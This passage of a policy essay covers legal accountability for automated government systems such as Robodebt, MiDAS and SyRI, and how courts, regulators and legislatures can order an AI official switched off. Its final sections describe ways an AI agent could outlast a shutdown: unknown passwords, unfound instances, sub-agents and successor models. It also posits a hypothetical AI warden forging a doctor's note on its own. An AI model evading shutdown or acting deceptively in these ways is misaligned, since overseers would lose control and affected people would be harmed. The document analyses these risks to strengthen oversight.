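A fine can still have some effect if a department has to pay it from its existing budget, because its managers then have less to spend. But they may cut services to cover it, and in a benefits agency this could hurt the people the fine was supposed to protect. The fine was probably less useful than the authority's public finding, based on its own investigation, that the administration had broken the law. That finding came late too, since the Dutch government had already resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, was leading a new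 cabinet a year later.

European data protection law lets each country decide whether its regulator may fine public bodies. Letting regulators direct these fines to the victims would make more sense, though the fines would then work much like compensation.

### How responsibility gets diluted

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 that so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He called this the "problem of many hands." MiDAS is a good example. One team drafted the forms, the legal department reviewed them, the head of policy looked at them, and the director approved them. Another team collected the money. Each could truthfully say that someone else had made the decisive choice. A court that examines one defendant at a time will often agree, because under section 1983 officials are liable only for their own actions,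 not their subordinates'.

Approval can also be a mere formality. Moffett-Massey's name was printed on the fraud notices under the words "authorized by", although no human had looked at the case. This made it seem that a responsible person had decided, but when the claimants sued her, the printed name did not show that she had decided anything about them.

Contractors make it even harder to assign responsibility. CSG recommended estimating claimants' income by spreading their earnings over time and making the questionnaire clearer. The agency adopted the first idea and ignored the second. FAST had promised software that complied with federal and state law, but argued that it had only followed the agency's instructions. It also argued that it could not be liable because MiDAS was not a "person". The judge rejected that argument, quoting the appeals court's remark that "MiDAS did not create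 itself". The claimants dropped the case after a settlement (Muyskens, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*, 2024), so no jury decided how much blame the companies deserved.

Finally, officials may not know what the system is doing. Moffett-Massey testified that she was unaware of any "issues" with MiDAS beyond an occasional hiccup, though she had the automatic findings switched off when staff told her they were too frequent. In Australia, senior officials told the Public Service Commission that they had been too busy to pay enough attention to the legal risks. Some also blamed their peers, bosses or junior staff.

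Ignorance is sometimes a fair excuse. Singleton could hardly have known how often the fraud findings were wrong, and she couldn't have stopped the collections even if she had. But if ignorance protects the people in charge, they have a reason not to ask questions. Automation makes it easier not to ask, because fewer subordinates see individual cases and complain.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem would arise even in a well-run organisation. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can adequately predict and control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. But a machine that learns changes the rules it acts on after it leaves the factory. Matthias concluded that if neither could have foreseen what it did, blaming either would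 be unjust, and nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon deliberately kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it might choose the wrong targets, the commander didn't choose the target, and the weapon can't be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting a war justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for deaths.

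Whoever decided to use a machine whose behaviour they could not predict can answer for taking that risk if it was unreasonable. The case for blaming them is weaker if the risk was small, the benefits were large and the decision was sensible at the time, because that amounts to blaming them for bad luck.

Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS had a responsibility gap in this sense. Anyone could have worked out by hand what averaging would do to a person with irregular earnings. Robodebt's officials went largely unpunished because they had left their jobs and prosecutors could not use the best evidence. In Michigan, the obstacle was qualified immunity. Legislators could fix these failures of law and organisation without solving any philosophical problem.

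AI agents are different because they choose their own steps. If nobody ordered the AI warden to forge a doctor's note and nobody had reason to expect it, Matthias's conditions may well hold. But his argument is about blame, and a state can still owe the prisoner compensation when nobody deserves blame, as an employer often does when an employee causes an accident. Where the gap exists, it therefore affects punishment much more than compensation.

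### The moral crumple zone

The opposite worry is that the wrong person takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

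In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software failed to classify her correctly, and Uber kept the vehicle's built-in emergency braking disabled whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone, according to investigators. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but her job was to monitor a machine that rarely required her to intervene, and people are bad at that kind of work.

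The courts did not treat junior staff this way over MiDAS. The trial judge dismissed the claims against Singleton and Mitchell because they had so little control. The rule that shielded senior officials from liability for their subordinates' actions also shielded subordinates from liability for their superiors'. But the danger grows when a government responds to such scandals by requiring a human to approve every decision. An official who has to approve 300 decisions a day, with perhaps a minute and a half for each, can't really check them, but will have signed any that turn out to be unlawful.

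### Naming a responsible official

One remedy is to name in advance a person who is accountable for the system. British financial regulators have done something similar for banks since 2016. Each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities, so managers can't easily say that a problem was somebody else's responsibility. If the bank breaks the rules in one of those areas, a regulator can penalise the manager responsible for it if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

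Naming a responsible official is not enough, as Moffett-Massey's printed authorisation shows. The named official would also need the power to switch the system off, enough staff to test it, and a duty to find out how it performs, for example by having humans redo a random sample of cases every month. Not knowing about an 85% error rate would then be a breach of that duty instead of a defence. The penalty would also have to apply to people who have resigned or retired, or the arrangement would fail as it did in Australia.

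Moffett-Massey became director six months after MiDAS went live, when others had already made most of the important choices. It would be fairer to name one person to answer for the decision to launch and another to answer for the system's operation at any given time. Albania's decrees make the prime minister responsible for Diella, which is clear but not very practical, because few people can discipline him.

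### Strict liability for the deploying agency

Under strict liability, whoever deploys a system pays for the unlawful harm it causes, even if they were careful. Victims wouldn't have to prove what a human official knew or which of seven parties made the decisive mistake, so the rule deals with both the problem of many hands and the unpredictability of AI agents. The agency should be liable, because an official who had to pay for harm they couldn't have prevented would be in the position Elish describes.

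The agency could then try to recover the money from the vendor. A contract could provide for this with a promise like FAST's that the software is lawful, although vendors would charge more to take on the risk, and a small vendor might go bankrupt. An agency might also avoid useful software because it fears the cost. This is less of a concern if the agency is equally liable for its human staff, because it would have no reason to prefer whichever method leads to more mistakes.

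A new EU directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software sold from December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. The waiter with the false debt of A$5,850 could claim under it only if the debt had also made him ill.

### A right to sue the government

Strict liability is of little use against a government that nobody can sue. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* notes that, after *Bauserman*, the state cannot use governmental immunity as a defence, at least to claims that it violated constitutional rights. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts this with *Egbert*, in which the US Supreme Court had moved the other way only weeks earlier.

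A right to sue helped victims more than anything else in these cases, but its main weakness was that it excluded so many of them. A short deadline for suing is especially unfair when an automated system is at fault, because people may not learn for years that the software made the same mistake with thousands of others. Legislators could count the deadline from the date the fault becomes public. They could also require the agency to find the victims in its own records and pay them without waiting for claims, which should be fairly easy when one rule caused all the errors.

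It is less clear that paying damages makes governments behave better. In 2025, the Michigan agency reached another settlement, worth $55 million, with more than 23,000 workers who had claimed benefits since March 2020, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). This dispute began before the state had paid anything over MiDAS, so it doesn't prove that damages fail to deter, although the agency had by then been fighting Bauserman's lawsuit for years.

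The delay also weakens deterrence. Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, well above the total value of the debts it unlawfully raised. A minister who expected to pay that bill would never have started the scheme, but the other party was in power by the time it arrived. The ministers who signed the 2025 settlement could use it to criticise their opponents. When the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, announced it, she blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies of the former Liberal government" (Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*).

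## Who has the legal power to order the system off?

An order to stop Robodebt in its first months would have helped its victims far more than compensation years later. The simplest such order comes from inside the agency. The director of Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, had the automatic fraud findings switched off. When an agency wants to keep an unlawful system running, the order has to come from a court, the central government, a regulator or the legislature. They all have to address it to people or organisations, because software has no legal duty to obey.

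### How a Dutch court stopped SyRI

System Risk Indication, or SyRI, was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. Municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax administration could ask the minister of social affairs to run it, and in practice they used it only in so-called problem districts. They pooled records on work, taxes, property, housing, benefits and much else. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that the system could not process.

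One office linked the files under pseudonyms and ran a risk model over them. The model assigned points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and anyone who reached a preset total became a potential hit. One warning sign was owning several lock-up garages and registering several cars within a short time. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then checked the hits, and the minister sent the agencies a risk report on each person who remained. The report marked the person as worth investigating but did not cut their benefits. People could ask whether a register held a report on them, but nobody notified them.

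In March 2018 a group of civil liberties organisations, later joined by a trade union federation, sued the state. The judges ruled more than 22 months after the suit began, on 5 February 2020. They turned away two individual claimants but let the main organisations sue on behalf of the people whose interests they represent. The Albanian deputies who challenged Diella had no such standing.

The judges decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and requires any interference with it to be necessary and proportionate. They agreed with the state that fighting fraud was a pressing need and that it could use new technology to do so. They did not require proof in advance that SyRI worked.

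The judges objected mainly to the secrecy. The law did not set out the warning signs, the type of algorithm or how the inspectorate had validated the model, and the state did not provide this information in court. People could hardly defend themselves against a report produced in this way, and the judges could not check whether the model singled people out for being poor or having an immigrant background. No independent body reviewed a project before it started, and the group that advised the minister consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

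This reasoning could be useful against other opaque systems, because the claimants only had to show that the state had left everyone unable to find out whether SyRI discriminated. Proving that it did would have been very difficult without seeing the model.

The judges declared that the provisions SyRI was based on had no binding effect for the claimants and the people they represented, so the minister could no longer lawfully run it. They did not order anyone to switch it off. They refused to make the state disclose the risk models, because the claimants could use a separate procedure in the administrative courts. They also refused to order the state to destroy all the data it had collected, and left in place a more general provision that lets agencies share data to combat fraud.

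### What the Dutch government did next

Eleven weeks after the judgment, Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, told parliament that the government would not appeal and would reject any new request to use SyRI (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020). The government gave up little, because no SyRI project was running and no request had arrived for some time. Van Ark also conceded that SyRI had not proved its worth. A parliamentary question in the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2019) cites an evaluation from the town of Capelle aan den IJssel, where none of 41 risk reports had led to further investigation.

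But van Ark wanted to develop a new instrument, and she wrote that the agencies' other risk-based checks had to continue. *The Algorithm Addiction*, a 2022 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, found that government bodies were still running some of these checks in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods, combining data on residents' water use, relationships, bank accounts and debts. Some project plans mentioned a risk model that had also played a part in the childcare benefits scandal. Legal experts, including the groups that had sued, considered the practice a slightly adapted SyRI.

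The minister then responsible, Carola Schouten, announced an external review. According to a government letter to the Dutch parliament, a review by the firm Pro Facto found that the agencies had not done enough to prevent discrimination. In November 2023, almost four years after the judgment, the government announced that it would halt all its neighbourhood projects against benefit fraud, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024).

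The ruling had some wider effect. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the employment agency began to review its fraud systems and that many municipal councils questioned the legality of local ones. But the judges had removed the legal basis of only one instrument, so officials could continue using similar methods under other provisions and argue that they were complying. The government has also read at least one other judgment narrowly. In 2023 an appeal court ruled that the border police could not use skin colour as a basis for identity checks. NL Times reports that the government concluded the ruling did not affect data-driven profiling more broadly.

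In May 2026, a subcommittee of a Dutch State Commission called for an end to the government's current data-driven profiling because of the risk of discrimination. One of its members, Sennay Ghebreab, said in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that such profiling had increased in recent years.

### What an injunction can do

US judges can stop a system with an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Under the federal rules, an injunction binds the parties to the case, their officers, employees and agents, and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey it. "Agents" here means people and companies, so an injunction over the AI warden would bind the officials responsible for the prison. If an official leaves, the order normally binds the successor.

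Whether a court order still applies after an agency replaces the software depends largely on how the judge words it. An order against using version 3 of a benefits model is easy to check, but the agency could evade it by installing version 4. An order against cutting anyone's benefits without human review would cover every later version, though the parties may return to court over what counts as a review.

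In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, but the judge can extend it. A preliminary injunction can then last until the end of the case, but the claimant must show that they are likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair.

The claimant must also show that future harm is likely. In 1983 the Supreme Court refused to let Adolph Lyons seek an injunction against chokeholds by the Los Angeles police, who had choked him during a traffic stop, because he could not show that they would probably do it to him again. Somebody whose benefits a program recalculates every month can show likely future harm fairly easily, but somebody whom a fraud model flagged once may not be able to.

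Courts have used injunctions against automated systems. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Nurses had previously made this decision. Under the algorithm, some severely disabled people lost many hours of care a week. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in 2017, and in 2018 a judge barred the state from using it because the responsible department had not given the public proper notice. The department tried to keep using it under an emergency rule, but the judge blocked that too. As with SyRI, the claimants won without having to prove that the calculation was wrong, but after such a ruling the government can use the system again once it corrects its procedure.

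### Stopping a nationwide system after *Trump v. CASA*

Until 2025, one claimant could sometimes get a federal policy blocked nationwide. Several judges issued such "universal" injunctions against President Trump's order to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held six to three that federal judges probably have no power to issue them. An injunction may go only as far as needed to give complete relief to the people or organisations that sued. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor objected that the government could then keep violating the rights of everyone who had not sued.

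Complete relief for one person sometimes benefits others. Justice Barrett's majority opinion gives the example of a neighbour who plays loud music. A judge can only order the neighbour to turn the music down or off, which helps the whole street.

An agency can usually adjust an automated system for one person without changing it for everyone else. Suppose a federal program wrongly cuts a veteran's disability payments. The agency can restore her money, exempt her from the program, and keep cutting everyone else's payments. This helps the veteran but gives the agency little reason to fix the program.

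The ruling left several other routes open:

| Route | Whom the order can protect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One person sues | That person | Everyone else has to sue too |
| Class action | Everyone in the same position | A judge must find the claims similar enough |
| A state sues | Possibly people across the country | The state must show its own loss, and that a narrower order would not prevent it |
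| Challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies | Possibly everyone the decision affects | The agency must have taken a final decision that a court can review |

Class actions can block an order quickly. Thirteen days after *CASA*, a federal judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order for a nationwide class of children. Later that month, a federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld a nationwide block that several states had won, because it thought a narrower one would not fully protect them.

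A program that applies one faulty rule to everybody seems well suited to a class action, though the trial judge in the MiDAS case refused to allow one. An AI agent that handles each file differently would be harder to challenge this way.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts "set aside" an unlawful agency decision, and the *CASA* majority expressly left that power alone. An agency that formally adopts a system in a written policy has made a decision that can be challenged, but if staff gradually hand over more tasks to an AI agent, there may never be such a decision. Since 1990, the Supreme Court has also made it difficult to use a single case to challenge how an agency runs a whole programme.

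### The US budget office's duty to discontinue

A central government office can act without a claimant. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, sets rules on how federal agencies use AI. In April 2025 its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum mostly urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets out when they must stop using it.

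The duty to stop covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that have a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that this includes software that decides on benefits, assesses visa applicants or identifies criminal suspects. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, the agency must also let affected people get a human review and appeal. If a system doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

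Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they met the minimum practices. The Biden administration memorandum that this one replaced had set a similar deadline of December 2024, so agencies that missed it had another 16 months.

An agency has several ways to keep a system that fails:

- **A waiver.** The agency's own Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to renew the waiver every year.
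- **A pilot.** A trial of limited scale and duration is exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies it.
- **A different label.** The agency can determine that a system is not high-impact after all, even if it belongs to a category that the memorandum presumes to be.

The minimum practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems at all.

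The Chief AI Officer is an odd choice to grant waivers, because the officer's other main job is to promote AI within the agency. Still, someone has to be able to grant exceptions, because shutting down a system that pays benefits could do more harm than a late impact assessment. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the waiver process comes from the Biden-era memorandum.

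OMB is supposed to check compliance. Agencies must report each waiver to it within 30 days, publish a summary, and be ready to document their practices when OMB asks. A reviewer who did not help develop the system must examine its impact assessment, but this reviewer works for the same agency. The memorandum does not require a public notice when an agency discontinues a system, so outsiders would have to compare the agency's published lists of AI uses from year to year to find out.

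Members of the public can't enforce the duty directly, because Vought's memorandum states in a footnote that it creates no rights or duties for them. A person harmed by a non-compliant system would need to rely on some other law.

The memorandum's definition of AI also leaves out software that follows only rules written by humans. Robodebt and MiDAS both worked this way, so a US federal agency could run either without having to meet the minimum practices.

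### Regulators under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act borrows much of its enforcement from product safety law. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which can investigate an AI system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If a system breaks the Act, the authority can require the company or public body responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company or body doesn't comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country.

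The Act also requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to build in human oversight, which can include a "stop" button or a similar way to halt the system safely. The public body that uses the system must assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it. If the body has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the authority.

High-risk systems include those that public bodies use to decide who gets essential benefits, but these duties do not apply yet. An EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, an authority would have little basis for ordering the withdrawal of a benefits system that lacks a stop button. The original Act also gave public authorities until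 August 2030 to make the systems they already used comply.

Some practices have been illegal since February 2025, including certain kinds of social scoring, in which people are treated badly without justification because of their past behaviour or personal characteristics. An authority doesn't have to wait until 2027 to act against these practices.

Member states decide how far their authorities can fine public bodies, as they do under data protection law. An authority may therefore be able to order a ministry to withdraw a system but not to fine it for refusing. It would then have to ask a court to enforce the order, or rely on public embarrassment to make the ministry comply.

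Like the US memorandum, the Act generally doesn't cover software that only executes rules written by humans. It also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The stop button is also a weak safeguard because the person who can press it works for the agency that wants the system to run, and a citizen who thinks the system is breaking the law can only complain.

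### Data protection authorities

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), European data protection authorities can already impose a temporary or permanent ban on processing personal data, whether the processing is done by AI or by simpler software. The order goes to the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use the data, which for SyRI was the minister. Very few AI officials could do their work without personal data, so a ban on processing is in effect an order to switch them off.

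The authority can investigate on its own initiative, without a claimant who has standing. EU law requires it to be fully independent of the government, whereas OMB's director serves the president. Even an investigation can be enough to get a system turned off. The Dutch tax service stopped using a fraud detection system after the data protection authority began investigating, the Digital Freedom Fund reports.

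Court disputes over a ban can last for years, as one did in Austria. The country's public employment service planned to use an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which would affect the help they received. In August 2020, the data protection authority banned it from January 2021 unless the service had a proper legal basis by then. A court overturned the ban in December 2020, but three years later a higher court overturned that ruling and sent the case back. An agency that can appeal against a ban has the same right to judicial protection as anyone else, but people subject to the system may wait a long time for a final ruling.

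The GDPR doesn't cover national security or police work against crime, which has separate rules. It also gives no one the power to stop software that breaks the law without using personal data, for example by approving an illegal discharge into a river.

### Legislatures

A legislature can ban a system, refuse to pay for it, or attach conditions to buying it. It doesn't have to show that the system broke any law. In the autumn of 2003, the US Congress used its control of spending against two data systems.

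The first, Total Information Awareness, was a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching for patterns in large amounts of personal data. Congress cut off its funding after a public outcry over privacy, but parts of the research continued at intelligence agencies under other names.

The other, CAPPS II, was meant to give every airline passenger a risk score. Congress barred the government from spending money to deploy it, except for tests, until congressional auditors had reported on eight questions, including the system's accuracy, its privacy protections and passengers' right to appeal. In February 2004 the auditors found that the government had fully addressed only one. The government abandoned CAPPS II that summer, and a narrower replacement started in 2009.

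Congress thus stopped CAPPS II before it could score the general public. The condition also put the burden of proof on the government, whereas in court it falls on the claimant. But when President Bush signed the law, he said he would treat the auditors' role as advisory, because in his view Congress could not let its own agents block the executive from carrying out a law. The disagreement never led to a confrontation because the government abandoned the system.

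O'Keefe and colleagues list several open questions about AI in the executive branch, including how far Congress can use conditions on procurement to control how government AI works, and whether it should approve individual systems for particular functions. Approving each system would give legislators a veto, but they would need enough technical staff to judge it, and software changes much faster than a yearly budget. A condition that applies to every system, such as a working shutdown procedure tested by outsiders, would probably last longer.

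Cutting funding is an unreliable way to stop a system that is already running. Congress can't easily stop paying for one program within a larger contract unless it knows the program exists. The president can also veto a funding ban, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In a parliamentary system, the government usually controls the majority that would have to vote against it. Albania's Socialists could end Diella's funding at any time but don't want to.

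Legislators can also provide a legal basis for data-sharing that might otherwise be open to challenge. A Dutch act that took effect in March 2025 sets conditions for data processing by four existing partnerships on matters such as organised crime and money laundering (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). In a May 2020 letter to the cabinet about the bill, the coalition behind the SyRI case pointed out that the government had accepted the ruling against SyRI by not appealing (Platform Burgerrechten, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2020).

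### When the executive holds the switch

A court, a regulator or a parliament can order a government system off, but normally has to rely on executive officials to carry out the order. Under the US memorandum, the executive also writes the rules, grants the exceptions and checks compliance. This arrangement works well when an agency has made a mistake that its superiors want to correct, but offers little protection when they ordered the violation themselves.

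Outsiders also have to find out whether officials have obeyed. In the Netherlands, journalists discovered the continued profiling after one of them made a freedom of information request to the city of Utrecht. Officials in Venlo, another Dutch city, continued a project that targeted migrant workers although their own data protection officer had criticised it. Internal documents obtained by Lighthouse Reports described ignoring privacy laws as a "political decision".

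Judges face the same difficulty. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how judges can be confident that they know how the executive is using AI. A judge can appoint an independent monitor, as a federal judge did for the office of Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio. A monitor for an AI official would need access to the official's logs and permissions, and enough technical knowledge to recognise the same software under another name.

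Even honest officials may receive the order too late. Suppose an agent cancels one visa every second, and a lawyer obtains an emergency order in 24 hours, which would be very fast. By then the agent has cancelled 86,400 visas. Even after the order, if only one visa holder has sued, the agent could lawfully keep cancelling everyone else's visas under *CASA* until a judge recognises a class or sets aside the underlying decision.

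*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the law should apply at the moment an agent acts, because courts review its conduct slowly and after the fact. A less ambitious solution is to delay when the agent's decisions take effect. In German administrative law, an objection to an official decision generally suspends it without a court order, with exceptions that include taxes and urgent police measures. If the 86,400 cancellations took effect only after a month, and an objection suspended them for longer, the speed of the software would matter much less.

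This kind of delay can't help when the harm is done as soon as the system acts. If an AI official gives the police a confidential file or hacks a rival politician's email, a later order can only stop it from doing so again. The victims then have to sue over what has already happened.

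## What does it take to switch off an AI official?

A judge can order a system switched off without specifying what "off" means. The officials who receive the order might withdraw a single permission, delete the software from every computer, or do something in between. These options differ in what they leave running and how easily somebody can undo them.

### Five degrees of "off"

An AI agent needs credentials, the digital keys and permissions that let software enter systems and act in an institution's name. Revoking them takes away the agent's powers, and stopping its running copies halts the software.

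| Step | What it stops | What survives | Can it be undone? | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw one permission | One kind of act, such as making payments | Everything else the agent does | Yes, in minutes | Restricted duties |
| Revoke all credentials | Every act that needs a login or digital signature | The running software, and tasks it has handed to other programs | Yes, by issuing new credentials | Suspension |
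| Stop the running instances | The agent's own computing | The weights, backups and any instance nobody found | Yes, though unsaved work may be lost | Arrest |
| Withdraw the model version | All use of that version, at one agency or everywhere | Other versions, including successors trained from it | Yes, if somebody kept the weights | Dismissal with a ban on rehiring |
| Delete the weights | New instances from the deleted files | Missed copies, the training data and existing successors | No, if every copy is gone | None, short of death |

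The mildest step, switching off only the function at fault, is often enough. In 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency stopped MiDAS from making fraud findings automatically but kept using the rest of the system.

An AI agent whose credentials have been revoked is roughly like a suspended official, who has no authority but can still phone former colleagues. It might keep filling in public web forms, for example, or use a password that nobody knew it had. Stopping the agent's instances prevents this, but any instance that nobody has found can keep running.

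An agent may also have set other agents to work, and Kolt points out that stopping it can then require intervening with each of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes deriving every sub-agent's credentials from those of the agent above it, so that revoking the top agent's credentials invalidates all the rest. A copy that the agent made without permission would have no valid credentials of its own. The paper lists testing this design in practice as an open question.

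An AI official's behaviour can persist after its weights are deleted. Developers can train a new model on the old one's outputs, and the new model may inherit much of the old one's behaviour, including the fault that led to the shutdown order.

### A benefits agent ordered off at noon

Suppose a national benefits agency uses an AI agent to pay claimants, write to them and update their files. If a judge orders the agent switched off, somebody has to revoke at least five things to comply.

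| What the agent uses | What to revoke | Who holds the key | What may still be moving at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Its right to sign payment files | The treasury or the agency's finance department | Files the bank has already accepted |
| Letters | Its account with a printing contractor | The contractor | Letters in the print queue |
| Case files | Its login to the database | The agency's IT staff | Half-finished updates |
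| Other software | Permissions it passed on, say to a program that reads documents | Whoever runs that program | Tasks the program has not finished |
| Computing power | The setting that keeps instances running | The vendor or a cloud company | Replacement instances |

The last row is easy to overlook. Cloud systems often restart a program that stops unexpectedly, because customers normally want that. If an engineer stops the instance without changing this setting, another may be running within a minute. Revoking the credentials first is safer, because the replacement would then start without any powers.

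Several of the people who hold these keys don't work for the agency, so the order has to reach them too. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests recording both when the agent's authority ended and when the software stopped. The judge could then work out how long the agent had run without authority.

Someone has to decide within hours what to do about pending payments. Bacs, the system that carries many British benefit payments, takes three working days, so a file that the agent sent on Wednesday pays out on Friday. Recalling the whole file could leave people without money for rent, but letting it through could underpay people whose benefits the agent had unlawfully cut. A sensible default would be to pay each claimant what they received before the agent last changed the amount, with a named human authorising the payments. This will overpay some people, but an overpayment is easier to correct than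 an eviction. The agent's unsent letters can wait, especially demands for repayment.

The agent's work is harder to replace. Suppose the agent reviewed 60,000 cases a month and a trained caseworker can review 15 a day, or 300 a month. The agency would need 200 caseworkers to keep up. If it kept only 20 when it brought in the agent, they would take ten months to get through one month's cases. An agency in this position will ask the judge for more time, and the judge will probably have to agree.

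The agency therefore has to prepare before anyone orders the agent switched off. It could keep an older and simpler system in working order, retain enough staff for urgent cases, and practise running without the agent once or twice a year. The EU already requires banks to prepare similarly, with tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers they depend on most. The staff and the drills would reduce the savings that justified the agent, so an agency would presumably be tempted to skip them.

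### When the vendor holds the switch

The vendor is the company that supplies an AI system to a public agency and often runs it. If the system runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can stop it in seconds, with or without an order. But if the agency holds a copy of the system's weights on its own computers, the vendor may not be able to stop it.

Vendors have cut off governments before. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's servers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Microsoft said its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. According to the newspaper, the unit had moved the data elsewhere before Microsoft acted.

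Government contracts can limit this power. The US General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, has long used a standard clause for commercial software. It forbids a supplier to suspend or revoke the government's rights unilaterally, except as the contract allows. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken the terms must take the dispute through legal channels and keep providing the service in the meantime. Read literally, the clause also applies to a supplier that discovers an agency is using its software unlawfully. It still lets a supplier decline to sell again when the contract ends.

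### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, tested how much control a vendor may keep over its AI. The department had been using special versions of Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

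In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Anthropic's view on surveillance was that AI made things possible that existing law had not been written to address.

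Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February. He said that other vendors would never have a veto over the department, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would remove Claude from the Pentagon and cut Anthropic off from the department's contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, without the restrictions.

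Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, and Hegseth announced the designation. But the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, citing the Washington Post, reports that a month after the president's order the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran because the software was so deeply embedded in its systems. The Pentagon's deadline for ending everything that involved Anthropic was 30 September, seven months after the order. Anthropic was not the obstacle, since Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

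### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March, writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The statute in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

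The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled differently on 25 September, two to one. The statute before it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority held that this requires no hostile motive. It also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not to retaliate for the company's public statements. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought this statute, too, required malicious intent.

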